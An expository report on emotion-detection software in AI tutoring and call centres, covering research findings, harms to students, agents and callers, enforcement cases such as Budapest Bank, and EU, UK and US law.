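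*Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (Feng, Fleig and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether a language model writes more empathetic replies when it receives information about the student's face. The researchers simulated 960 conversations about school mathematics and science. GPT-5.1 played the student, who was usually silent, and chose a video of a real person posing an expression. Software measured the facial movements and converted them into phrases such as "moderately smiles", which the researchers added to the tutor's prompt.

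Five people compared replies with and without the description in 100 conversations for each of three tutor models. They scored the version with the description +1 if they judged that it responded better to the student's face, −1 if worse and 0 if equal. The average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.35 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These averages exclude conversations in which the raters had no overall preference, between 28 and 47 of the 100 for each model. The raters also found the replies with the description slightly clearer as teaching. Sending the model a picture of the strongest expression worked better than sending a random frame from the video.

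The results show that language models can use such descriptions, which is a useful engineering result. But the study involved no students, so it could not measure learning, and the faces were posed. People often smile when they are frustrated, so a tutor that reads "moderately smiles" might congratulate a student who is about to give up. Feng and colleagues say the next step is to test the method with real students and measure whether they learn more.

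### Costs for students

The measured benefits are modest, so even small drawbacks matter. The most direct is that the tutor may respond to the wrong emotion. In the trial of *MathBuddy*, participants corrected the tutor's estimates afterwards, and 43% of the emotions it had labelled negative turned out to be something else. It also recognised only 15% of neutral moments, because its designers set it to favour any sign of emotion over none. As a result, many students who were just working got responses meant for unhappy students.

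Unneeded encouragement does little harm, though in the AutoTutor trial more knowledgeable learners did worse with the encouraging tutor in the first session. Changing the task is riskier. If a program gives easier exercises whenever it estimates frustration, and it consistently misreads one student's careful pace, she could spend a year on work she has already mastered. Embarrassment may also do lasting damage. D'Mello and colleagues warn that one intense episode can turn a student against a whole course, while mild anxiety over a long period might matter less.

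Being watched is a drawback even when the estimates are right. Students in the survey by Han and colleagues disliked it, and some may change how they behave. A student who hides a frown from the camera also hides it from her teacher, and one who knows that the tutor scores her messages may be less willing to type "I don't get any of this". The trial of *MathBuddy* couldn't detect such effects, because the webcam was on in both sessions and only the tutor's responses changed. Measuring them would require a comparison with students who have no camera. Log-based detectors don't need a camera, but students may not know they are being monitored, and so can't object.

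Records of the estimates can outlast the lesson. When researchers ran the ASSISTments detectors on old logs, the estimates helped to predict who would enrol in college years later, so schools and researchers have reason to want such records long after they stop being useful for teaching. An error that would have caused one needless hint could then affect how next year's teacher sees a student, who may never learn that the record exists. Such concerns are behind the European Union's ban on most software that infers students' emotions from their faces or voices.

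Deleting images of students' faces does not fully protect their privacy. *MathBuddy* does not store the images after estimating students' emotions, but its researchers kept the estimates and analysed them for each participant. A tutor needs an estimate for its next few replies at most, so a school could require the software to delete the estimates as well as the images when the lesson ends. Teachers would lose reports on individual students, and researchers would lose the logs from which they have learned most of what they know about emotion in tutoring software.

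## How call centres use the estimate, and what it does to callers and agents

In a call centre, unlike in a tutoring program, an estimate of one person's emotion often affects someone else. If software classifies a caller as angry, an agent may have to take the call, change her tone, or explain the conversation to a manager later.

The table lists the main uses, roughly in order of how much harm a mistake can do to one person.

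| Use | Who mainly benefits | What a false alarm does | What a miss does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing an angry caller from a machine to a person | Caller | Takes up an agent's time | Leaves the caller with the machine |
| Choosing which agent takes the call | Caller and company | Ties up a skilled agent | Gives an angry caller to a beginner |
| Prompting the agent during the call | Company, and sometimes both speakers | Distracts the agent | Nothing changes |
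| Making the caller sound calmer | Agent | Can hide fear or urgency | The agent hears the full anger |
| Reporting on all calls together | Company | Inflates the totals | Lowers the totals |
| Scoring individual agents | Company | Can cost an agent pay or a job | Leaves poor service uncorrected |

Researchers have measured the accuracy of emotion detectors much more often than their effects on call centres. A convincing trial would randomly choose which calls or agents get the software, then compare satisfaction, sales, stress or staff turnover between the two groups. The closest experiments tested the effects of displaying emotion to customers rather than detecting it.

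### Passing an angry caller to a person

An automated line that detects anger can transfer the caller to someone with more freedom to solve the problem, but needless transfers add up. In the earlier example of 10,000 calls, the detector flagged 80 angry callers and 990 others. If agents spent five minutes on each of the 990, that would take about 82 hours, or roughly an hour for each angry caller the detector found. Some of the 990 would have wanted a person anyway, but the rest would lengthen the queue for everyone.

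Callers may also learn what the detector rewards. Yifan Yu, Wendao Xue and colleagues modelled this mathematically in *When Emotion AI Meets Strategic Users*. In their model, an organisation gives limited resources to customers whose negative emotions the software detects, and customers can misrepresent how they feel. A simplified version of the reasoning is that pretending to be furious pays when

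(chance of the reward if furious − chance if calm) × value of the reward > cost of pretending

Suppose callers flagged by the detector get a £20 discount, and a calm customer dislikes shouting enough that she would do it only for more than £5. A perfect detector flags everyone who shouts and nobody else, so shouting is worth £20 to her, and customers like her start to shout. With a poor detector that flags 60% of shouters and 40% of calm callers, shouting raises her chance of a discount by only 20 percentage points. That is worth £4 on average, so she doesn't shout.

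This is why Yu and colleagues conclude that stronger detection is not always better for society. *How Can (A)I Help You?*, an article from Yu's business school, Texas McCombs, describes the danger as a "rat race" of emotional escalation, which would be unpleasant for agents. But noise also harms callers, since the poor detector in the example refuses 40% of those who really are furious. A company could avoid the problem more simply by not tying discounts to anger. The conclusion also comes from a model, and real callers may not know how the company decides whom to transfer.

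Yu also suggests the opposite arrangement, in which software handles angry callers first and people step in when a case needs more nuance or the customer demands more. This would spare agents some abuse, but it would leave the angriest callers with a machine, and they are often angry because a machine misunderstood them. The model can't show which arrangement callers prefer, but a company could find out by randomly assigning flagged callers to one or the other and asking them afterwards.

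### Choosing which agent takes the call

Boyd and Andalibi describe a patent application for a system that would use estimated emotions to record how well each agent handles different callers, then assign calls based on that record. An agent who does well with angry callers would get more of them.

Suppose ten agents take 100 calls each in a day, and 100 of the 1,000 callers are angry. With random assignment, each agent gets about ten angry callers. If the software instead sends all the angry callers to the two agents with the best records, those two get 50 each. Callers probably get better service, but the two best agents have harder work. If a manager then compares the average sentiment of each agent's calls, those two may also look like the worst in the team, because half their callers were already angry when the call began.

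Boyd and Andalibi cite research linking angry customers to emotional exhaustion among call-centre workers, and they expect this kind of routing to burn out the agents rated most highly. That is plausible, but a patent application can't show what happens to staff turnover. A cap on angry calls per shift, or extra pay for taking them, would reduce the risk whether or not the prediction is right.

### Prompts during the call

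The best-known product for live prompts is Cogito. The Outline's *This software encourages call center workers to do more emotional labor*, a summary of a report in *Wired*, describes its use at the insurer MetLife. When an agent sounded tired, a small coffee cup appeared on her screen to remind her to sound more engaged. When a customer sounded emotional, whether pleased or annoyed, she saw a heart. Like Petrushin's "agitation" category, the heart doesn't distinguish between these emotions, so the agent has to work out which one it means. A competing product, CallMiner, gave agents soothing phrases and a reminder to calm down when a customer was annoyed.

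An agent who follows these prompts is doing emotional labour, a term the sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild coined in 1983 for managing one's feelings and their display because the job requires it. She may use surface acting, which changes only what she shows, for example by brightening her voice when the coffee cup appears. Or she may use deep acting and try to change what she feels, for example by picturing how worried the caller must be until she feels some sympathy. Emotional labour can lower job satisfaction and increase stress and burnout.

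A prompt could make this work easier by pointing out something the agent had missed. It could also add to it, because she now has to meet the software's criteria as well as satisfy the caller. Boyd and Andalibi argue that the extra work grows with the detector's error rate. If the software classifies an agent's quiet manner as tiredness, she has to put on a livelier voice even though the caller was content. On this argument, agents whose voices the software misreads most often have the most extra work.

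In *Emotion AI at Work* (2023), by Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, a customer service representative describes working under such a system as exhausting. When it judged that she wasn't "perky enough", it whispered to her that she needed to smile more.

The best controlled evidence on displayed emotion comes from debt collection. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports two randomised field experiments at a loan-collection firm, comparing human employees with AI agents that borrowers did not know were AI. The AI agents displayed the required emotions more accurately than the employees. They also collected 49% to 94% more when their instructions suited the case, which meant a positive tone for borrowers who were slightly behind and a negative one for those who were repeatedly late. When the instructions were unsuitable, the AI agents did worse than the employees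 because they followed the instructions anyway.

These results suggest that the emotion in an agent's voice affects what customers do, so a good prompt could measurably increase sales or payments. They are also evidence against prompts that always ask for more cheerfulness, because an agent who ignores a bad prompt may do her job better than one who follows it. The measured gain went to the lender, and payments collected don't show how borrowers felt about being pressed by a stern voice.

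A trial of live prompts would need a control group of agents who get the same prompts at random moments, a kind of control the AutoTutor trial lacked. Those agents might benefit just as much from an occasional reminder to be friendly.

### Making the caller sound calmer

Software can also change the caller's voice before it reaches the agent. The Japanese telecoms company SoftBank announced a system in 2024 that makes an angry voice sound calmer without changing the words. Unlike the other uses, it is meant mainly to protect the agent.

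Softening callers' voices would probably help agents more with shouting than with abuse, since an insult is still hurtful in a mild voice. Park and colleagues' simulated calls, in which actors shouted or swore at working agents, would be a good way to test this. Researchers could soften the callers' voices in a random half of the calls and compare the agents' reports of how much effort each call took.

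A false alarm can hurt the caller. Detectors that rely mainly on arousal confuse fear with anger, so the software could make a frightened person sound composed. In Bartelds and colleagues' test, a bank customer's fear was the only sign that someone might be forcing the transfer. An agent who heard a softened voice would miss that sign. Even when the caller is angry, an agent who can't hear the anger may answer too cheerfully and make things worse. A safer design would tell the agent that the software had altered the voice and let her switch to the original.

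### Reports on all calls together

Companies also combine the estimates from many calls to see which products, policies or faults upset people. Analysing every call makes it easier to spot recurring problems and the training needed to address them, according to Pannini and Benassi's *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (2026).

A detector can be useful for this even when most of its individual alarms are wrong. Take the detector that catches 80% of angry callers and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 1% of callers are angry, it flags 10.7% of calls. If a billing error raises the share of angry callers to 5%, it flags 13.5%. With 10,000 calls in each period, chance is very unlikely to explain that difference. The raw figures still make a fivefold increase look like a rise of about a quarter, so the company should correct them:

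true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

For the second period, this gives (13.5% − 10%) / (80% − 10%) = 5%.

The correction works only while the error rates stay the same. If a software update raised the false-alarm rate from 10% to 12% and the callers didn't change, the formula would show the share of angry callers rising from 1% to about 3.8%. A manager might then waste time looking for a cause, such as a billing error.

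Nobody's pay depends on a total of this kind, and the random errors largely cancel out. The company still has to analyse every caller's voice to produce it, usually without any benefit to that caller. Companies can also use the same estimates to single out callers, as Budapest Bank did when it ranked customers for a call back. Hungary's data protection authority fined the bank as a result.

### Scores for individual agents

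Once a company has an estimate for every call, it can sort the estimates by agent. Pannini and Benassi surveyed more than 700 workers at British call centres in November 2025. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents were under constant voice recording, which typically includes sentiment analysis. The share whose calls get a sentiment score is probably somewhat lower, because not all recording includes the analysis.

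Pannini and Benassi also interviewed union representatives from eight call centres, who told them that sentiment-related measures can affect variable pay by up to 40%. On a £3,000 bonus, that would be up to £1,200. The 40% is the upper limit the representatives reported, so it doesn't show what a typical agent stands to lose.

Some workers saw their scores drop without explanation after the software arrived. Managers and suppliers usually assured them that it analysed only the technical content of the conversation. Many representatives doubted this, and suspected that the software was sensitive to accents and could disadvantage neurodivergent staff. They had no proof, but many managers understood too little about the scoring to rule it out.

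Agents felt less negative about the software in workplaces where they could more easily challenge a score and a manager could correct it. This finding comes from comparing workplaces, and employers that listen to complaints about scores may also treat their staff better in other ways. Still, it is one of the few findings that suggest a change call centres could make right away.

Reviewing scores properly takes time. If an agent handles 400 calls a month and the software wrongly flags 10% of them, a manager has 40 calls to check. At six minutes each, that takes four hours a month per agent, or 48 hours for a team of 12. Most employers would probably check only the calls that agents dispute. For that to be fair, agents must be able to see each score and the part of the call that caused it.

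#### What inventors have proposed

Boyd and Andalibi's study of 86 American patent applications suggests that applicants planned from early on to score staff. They named customer service more often than any other industry, in 15 applications. In 19, they expected employers to use the output to evaluate workers' performance. Forty-one applications did not describe the training data, so nobody could judge from them whether the detector would suit the workers it was meant to assess.

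Some proposed systems detect only anger or other negative states, so they can record an agent's failures but not her successes. They might even penalise an agent for sounding upset on a customer's behalf when the customer needed that sympathy.

Patent applicants have reasons to claim as many uses as possible, and many of these inventions may never reach a workplace. The applications are therefore good evidence of what developers considered useful, but not of what employers do.

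#### What workers describe

In 2021, Roemmich and colleagues interviewed 15 American workers for about 90 minutes each. Six of them, including three customer service representatives, knew that their employer used software to infer their emotions. The other nine imagined how they would react if their employer added such software to the monitoring they already had.

One representative's call centre analysed webcam recordings of its staff. He said that everyone felt obliged to sign the consent form to keep their job, and that a colleague who didn't sign had to leave. Another colleague's performance review, based partly on the video tracking, suggested that the person was dissatisfied, and managers began to question whether that person could do the job. Staff complained to each other about the system only in person, so that their complaints would not be recorded.

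A healthcare aide described a colleague whose employer raised concerns about her negative emotions and lack of warmth towards patients. The colleague was pregnant and had not told anyone at work, but felt forced to disclose it to explain herself. She left after the employer told her to improve or quit.

Some workers also used emotional labour to protect their privacy. One teacher, whose employer used software to analyse her face and voice during online lessons, carefully controlled both to hide her dislike of the lesson plan. This would make the software's estimates less useful to her employer, since they would partly measure her acting ability.

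Fifteen interviews can show that such things happen but not how often. To try to avoid hearing only from people with a grievance, the researchers recruited workers who knew about monitoring in general. Even so, the accounts come only from workers, and their employers might describe the same events differently.

An employer can't answer every objection by promising better accuracy, because some of these harms would remain even if the software were perfect. Boyd and Andalibi's point about pleasing two audiences mostly concerns errors, so a better detector would reduce that burden. But the software apparently detected something real about the pregnant worker, and a more accurate detector would find more of what workers want to keep private.

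### Co-op Legal Services

A British case from October 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether software scores emotion at all. Co-op Legal Services advises people on wills, probate and estates, and many of its callers are recently bereaved. It uses a system built on an OpenAI model to record and score every customer call. *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026), which relays an investigation by *The Guardian*, reports that the system assesses more than 50 aspects of each call and gives managers pass or fail scores. The company had introduced the system within the previous two months for dozens of staff, partly to improve sales.

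A whistleblower called the system "oppressive and dystopian". One worker said that, unlike occasional compliance checks, it monitors every word. The company replied that the tool supports staff and doesn't make decisions. A spokesman quoted in *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026) said that reviewing all conversations allows more informed coaching and helps keep empathy "at the heart of the support we provide". The company had received no formal complaints, and a recent staff survey contained no negative comments about the system.

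Neither side's evidence is strong. A few anonymous workers may not represent dozens of colleagues, but two months is a short time in which to expect a formal grievance, especially from people who have just learned that their employer listens to everything. A staff survey shows little unless it asked about the system.

The published accounts don't list the 50 criteria, so it is unclear whether any of them concern emotion. The company's emphasis on empathy suggests that some might. But a system can score empathy either by checking conduct, such as whether the agent offered condolences or let the caller finish, or by estimating from her voice or words how warm she sounded. A recording can settle whether she offered condolences, but if the software rates her as sounding cold, she can only offer her own opinion against the estimate.

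Other employers say they score conduct. Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026) compares the case with Burger King, which is testing a headset assistant that detects phrases such as "please" and "thank you" in 500 American restaurants. Burger King says it uses the results to understand service patterns and coach staff, not to score individuals for using particular phrases. The Week's *The (ongoing) fight against workplace AI surveillance* notes that AI systems in call centres often fail agents for departing from the script.

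Conduct scores are easier to check than emotion scores, but they aren't necessarily kinder to callers or agents. A bereaved caller may need the agent to drop the script, and an agent who recites condolences to satisfy a checklist is doing emotional labour for the software. The objection to constant monitoring applies equally to both kinds of score.

### How well the employers' case holds up

Employers argue mainly that scoring every call lets them judge all agents by one standard, improve training, and give early help to agents under stress.

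The claim about a single standard is stronger than critics usually admit. Suppose one agent handles 10% of her calls badly and another 20%, and a supervisor listens to five of each agent's calls a month. The weaker agent will have more bad calls in the sample only about half the time. About one time in six the better agent will have more, and otherwise they will tie. A bonus based on five calls therefore depends largely on chance, even if the supervisor is perfectly fair.

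Scoring every call removes most of that luck, but not a consistent bias such as the one against an accent described earlier. Suppose the software catches 80% of both agents' badly handled calls and wrongly flags 10% of the weaker agent's good ones. It will flag 24% of his calls. If it wrongly flags 20% of the better agent's good calls because of her accent, it will flag 26% of hers. The better agent will then get the worse score in most months. It would be fairer for people to judge a larger random sample of each agent's calls, and for the company to compare the software's results with those judgements before any pay depends on the software.

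Emotion scoring could plausibly improve training, but an employer can learn that many agents struggle with the same question from a report on all calls together, without scoring individuals. Individual coaching does need individual information. Some indirect evidence supports the idea that software helps less experienced staff. *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents* (2025) describes a field study at a meal-delivery company, where adopting AI improved how agents who worked only in chat said they felt, especially newer and weaker performers. It made agents who combined chat with other work feel worse. The study concerned AI adoption in customer service, not emotion scoring, but it suggests that an average improvement can hide a group that is worse off.

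The claim about stress depends least on analysing agents' voices, since the month-long South Korean study predicted stressful calls from the call log alone. Bromuri and colleagues, who used the sound of calls, proposed early warnings for agents. Neither study tested whether a warning or a break reduced stress or kept anyone in the job.

An employer who wants to help could send the estimate only to the agent, with the offer of a five-minute break she can ignore. A false alarm would then do very little harm. If the estimate goes to her manager instead, it can end up in a performance review as a sign that she isn't coping, and an agent who expects that will try to sound fine.

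## What the law allows in classrooms and call centres

A call centre in the European Union is probably breaking the law if it uses software to score how angry its agents sound. Since 2 February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned software that infers emotions at work or in education, with narrow exceptions. The ban doesn't cover callers, so the call centre may analyse their voices if it follows other rules.

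### The ban and the reasons for it

Article 5(1)(f) of the Act applies when four conditions hold together.

1. Someone sells the system, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it. Both the supplier and the school or employer can therefore break the law.
2. The system infers a person's emotions.
3. It does so in a workplace or an educational institution.
4. Its purpose is neither medical nor safety-related.

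The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) limit the ban to systems that work from biometric data, a condition the article itself doesn't contain. The Act defines biometric data as data that come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as the face, voice or way of typing. The Commission took this limit from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, to keep the ban consistent with the other rules. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

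Recital 44, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives the reasons for the ban. It cites doubts about the science, chiefly that people express emotion differently across cultures and situations, and warns that the software can discriminate and intrude on privacy. Those objections apply to callers as much as to agents, but the ban covers only workplaces and schools because the imbalance of power there leaves workers and students poorly placed to refuse.

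The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, to cover contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants. Educational institutions can be public or private, online or in person, and for students of any age. "Emotion" is also a broad term. The Act's examples include anger, satisfaction and shame but not boredom or confusion. The list is open, however, and the guidelines treat measuring employees' boredom as prohibited. Calling anger an "angry attitude" does not avoid the prohibition. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions because they are physical states.

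The medical and safety exception is narrow. Therapeutic uses must involve certified medical devices, and the safety exception covers protecting life and health but not preventing theft. An employer may measure anxiety in someone who handles dangerous chemicals, but may not reuse the result to judge their work. General monitoring of stress, burnout or depression doesn't qualify.

This probably rules out the early warnings of stress that Bromuri and colleagues proposed, because the warnings would be based on the sound of agents' calls. A prediction from the call log alone, as in the South Korean study, uses no biometric data.

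### How the Commission applies it

Most of the cases in this table come directly from the Commission's guidelines.

| Use | Under the ban | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its agents' anger by voice or webcam | Banned | The agents are at work |
| The software only helps agents to train | Allowed | Personnel managers must not see the results, which must not affect assessment or promotion |
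| A call centre tracks callers' anger by voice | Not banned | Callers are customers |
| A school infers students' interest and attention | Banned | The students are in education |
| A school tracks students' gaze in an online exam to catch cheating | Not banned | The system infers no emotion |
| Someone chooses to use a language app that infers emotion | Not banned | No institution is involved |
| A school requires its students to use that app | Banned | The school has brought it into education |
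| Software infers emotion from written text | Outside the ban | Text is not biometric data |
| Software infers a worker's or student's emotion from typing rhythm | Inside the ban | The way a person types is biometric data |
| Software helps an autistic student or employee to understand other people's emotions | Allowed | The purpose is medical |

The training exception is the least secure of these. It does not appear in Article 5(1)(f), so an employer who uses it is relying on the Commission's interpretation. Its limits are also hard to enforce, because a manager who sees an agent's results in order to coach her may be influenced by them when setting her bonus. The safest approach would be to show the results only to the agent.

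### Cases that remain unclear

A detector that uses a tutoring system's logs falls between written text and typing rhythm. Wrong answers and hint requests are content, like text, while response times are closer to rhythm. The Commission describes behavioural biometrics as distinctive features of people's movements, gestures and motor skills. A forty-second pause before a hint request shows little about how a student moves her hands, so detectors like those for ASSISTments are probably outside the ban. That position would be much harder to defend if a detector also used the timing of individual keystrokes or the pressure on a mouse.

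The opposing argument is that the Act's definition covers behavioural characteristics generally, which could include a pattern of pauses. The Commission's example of a school inferring interest and attention also doesn't specify a signal. A cautious school could avoid the question by choosing a tutoring system that responds to three wrong answers without first estimating frustration. It would lose little, because the estimates are often wrong.

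Gaze raises a similar problem. A tutoring system that repeats a sentence when a student looks away might be allowed, like exam software that only records where students look. But if the system infers that the student is bored or that her mind is wandering, that is the kind of inference the Commission says schools may not make. A school using *MathBuddy*, which analyses both text and faces, could switch off the camera and keep the text model.

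A score for call-centre agents that combines words and tone of voice falls under the ban if it estimates emotion, because it still uses biometric data. A score based only on a transcript is probably outside the ban, although the guidelines' example is the tone of a written article, not a transcribed call. An employer that uses an audio model on the whole recording is in a weaker position, because it can't show that tone of voice played no part. Transcribing the call first and giving the model only the text would avoid this problem.

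The guidelines also allow software to detect "readily apparent" expressions, such as a smile or a raised voice, provided it doesn't infer emotion from them. Software could count how often an agent raised her voice, but not report that she was angry. A manager would probably infer the anger anyway, so the distinction protects agents less than it seems to. The coffee cup that Cogito showed to tired-sounding agents is a borderline case because fatigue is a physical state rather than an emotion, but the cup reminded agents to sound more engaged, and a regulator could reasonably decide that the software was judging enthusiasm.

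Systems that analyse the agent's and caller's voices together are another difficulty. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, notes that the guidelines deal with such cases only superficially. In an example about supermarket and bank cameras, the Commission requires that the system track no employees and have sufficient safeguards. A call centre that records the two speakers on separate channels can discard the agent's channel before analysis. If both speakers are on one channel, the system would score some of the agent's speech whenever it mistook the agent's voice for the caller's.

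Even if a system perfectly separated callers' emotions from agents', a company could average the emotions of each agent's callers and use the result to judge the agent. The ban might not apply, because the company would infer only the callers' emotions, although the agent would suffer the consequences.

If the Court of Justice rejected the Commission's biometric limit, the ban would also cover sentiment analysis of agents' chat messages and probably log-based detectors. If it instead adopted the definition in the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, the ban would apply only where the data could identify the person, which would exclude many emotion detectors. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that another recital ties the Act's concept of biometric data to the GDPR's. It also says it is unclear whether the ban covers products that infer emotion only as a secondary function, such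 as software that mainly transcribes meetings.

### Duties on uses that remain legal

The Act classifies emotion recognition from biometric data as "high-risk" where it does not ban it, which means the practice is legal but subject to extra duties. The EU has postponed most of these, but the duty to inform people already applies.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is analysing them |
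| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules for emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2030 | The high-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities |

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give call-centre software that analyses callers' tone, pitch and volume as an example of a high-risk system. This applies whether the company wants statistics on satisfaction or wants to pass angry callers to a person, and whether or not the software identifies the caller. Companies would therefore have the same duties for reports on all calls together, which do individual callers little harm, as for live routing. The consultation on the draft closed in July, and *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the date for the final version.

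Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, use suitable training and test data, document their systems, keep logs, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. They must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, so a supplier could declare a respectable balanced accuracy for a detector whose alarms are mostly false in ordinary use. Buyers should therefore ask what share of alarms would be correct at the base rate in their own setting.

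The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also lets a supplier that lawfully sells one unit of a system before that date keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This creates an incentive to leave an old caller-anger detector unchanged. Replacing its underlying speech model would probably count as a significant change, but it is less clear that retraining that model on new calls would.

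The same regulation makes it easier to check for the differences between groups described earlier. Suppliers and users of high-risk systems may exceptionally process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data won't work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. This provision doesn't require a call centre that uses the software to test whether it misreads an accent.

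Scoring agents from transcripts can avoid the ban and still be high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists tools for managing workers among the high-risk uses, so software that evaluates agents' performance would face the high-risk rules from December 2027 even if it never estimated an emotion.

Most tutoring software faces lighter rules. According to the European Commission, tutoring systems that give feedback, adjust difficulty or show teachers how students are progressing are generally not high-risk under the education heading, because they don't decide a student's future. That changes if a teacher uses the system's reports to set grades, or if the system determines which course a student may enter. A log-based boredom estimate could start as feedback and become high-risk when a school adds it to an end-of-term assessment. The ban still applies to systems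 that infer emotion from a student's face or voice, even if they are meant to help the student.

The duty to inform people comes from Article 50(3). It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The duty falls on the organisation using the system and covers analysis during or after a call, so a company that processes recordings overnight must also tell callers. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

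The notice only has to reveal that the system is operating, not why. The GDPR separately requires organisations to explain why they use personal data, so a call centre needs to do both. The familiar message that calls "may be recorded for training purposes" would do neither for emotion analysis. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* points out that a notice doesn't legalise a banned use, so telling agents that software is scoring their anger doesn't make the scoring lawful.

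### The Budapest Bank decision

The best-documented enforcement case was brought under the GDPR, before the AI Act. *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a summary published by the European Data Protection Board, describes the case against Budapest Bank, which recorded every customer-service call. Each night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated the caller's emotional state. It then ranked callers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees chose whom to ring back. The bank kept the results with the recordings for 45 days.

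The bank also used them on its staff. *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine*, by the law firm CMS, lists rating the quality of employees' work among the bank's purposes.

The Hungarian data protection authority found several failures.

- The bank had not told callers about the analysis, and they had no way to object to it. The bank had known this when it planned the system.
- Its own impact assessment recognised a high risk to people's rights, but the protections it described existed only on paper.
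- It had no valid legal basis. Companies can sometimes use personal data without consent if their legitimate interests outweigh the person's, but they have to weigh the two properly. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports in Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022) that the bank had not done so.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority required a separate balancing of interests for employees because their subordinate position makes them vulnerable. The AI Act later used a similar argument for the ban. The authority treated the voice analysis as ordinary personal data, not as biometric data with special protection, so the bank lost even under the less demanding rules.

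In February 2022 the authority ordered the bank to stop analysing callers' emotions and to continue the rest of the processing only if it complied with the GDPR. It also fined the bank 250 million forints (about €650,000), its highest fine up to then according to DLA Piper's *Record GDPR fine by the Hungarian Data Protection Authority* (2022). Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) reports that a court later upheld the decision.

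If the bank started the same system today, it could legally rank callers if it told them about the ranking, had a valid legal basis and let them object, though high-risk duties might apply later. The AI Act would ban the bank from rating staff by the emotion in their voices, and neither notice nor a balancing exercise would make that legal.

Breaking the ban in Article 5(1)(f) can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. No authority seems to have announced such a fine by early December 2026, perhaps partly because countries have been slow to set up the bodies that enforce the Act.

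### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent ban. A British call centre can analyse its agents' voices if it complies with the UK GDPR, which requires a legal basis, clear information for the agents, and an impact assessment when the risk is high. The AI Act also applies to providers outside the EU if the output of their system is used there, so the ban could cover a British company that sends emotion scores to managers in Dublin.

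The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, warned in 2022 that it had yet to see emotion analysis technology that met the legal requirements. The warning did not ban the technology, and the companies described earlier have continued to score British agents.

In February 2024 the regulator ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 workers. Serco had not shown why it needed biometrics when identity cards would do, and staff had no real chance to refuse. The regulator might reason similarly about an employer that scores emotion, which would have to show why it needs the software when a supervisor can listen to a sample of calls. The employer could argue that small samples are unfair to agents, which is a better argument than Serco had, but it would then need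 evidence that the software is fairer.

Call-centre agents can also turn to discrimination law. Under the Equality Act 2010, a practice that particularly disadvantages people of one ethnic or national origin is unlawful unless the employer can justify it. This could cover a detector that misclassifies an accent as irritation. Disabled agents can ask for reasonable adjustments, such as having their calls left out of the scoring. Discrimination is hard to prove in practice because the employer holds the scores needed to show a difference between groups.

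### The United States

American federal law contains no general ban on inferring emotions at work or in schools. Most of the relevant rules govern how companies collect voice and face data, or whether their decisions discriminate, so software that is lawful in one state can expose a company to costly legal claims in another.

The best-known biometric law, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, requires private companies to give written notice and obtain a written release before collecting a "voiceprint" or a scan of face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. A company with 500 agents could therefore owe between $500,000 and $2.5 million.

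It is less clear that emotion software collects a voiceprint. In 2024 a federal appeals court decided, in a case about photographs on Facebook, that the law covers only data that can identify someone. A score for pitch and loudness can't do that. The long lists of numbers that newer speech networks produce might identify a speaker, because they can carry information about who is speaking as well as how. Software that maps faces is more open to legal claims. In 2022 a federal judge in Illinois allowed a claim to proceed against Brainshark, whose sales-coaching software analysed employees' faces in practice videos.

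The Illinois law exempts government bodies and many financial institutions, so it would not have protected public school students or the customers of a bank like Budapest Bank in Illinois. Texas and Washington also have biometric laws, but individuals can't sue under the Texas law, which the state's attorney general enforces.

Other state laws apply to employers whether or not the data are biometric.

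- Since 2022, New York has required private employers to tell new staff in writing if they monitor phone calls, email or internet use.
- Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in decisions such as discipline, promotion and dismissal, and has required them to notify workers when they use it for such decisions.
- California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, warn that software analysing applicants' tone of voice or facial expressions may discriminate by characteristics such as national origin or disability.

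The Illinois law comes closest to addressing biased emotion scores because it covers the effect on workers, whatever the employer intended. It doesn't help an agent whose score is wrong for a reason, such as a naturally flat voice, that is unrelated to a protected characteristic.

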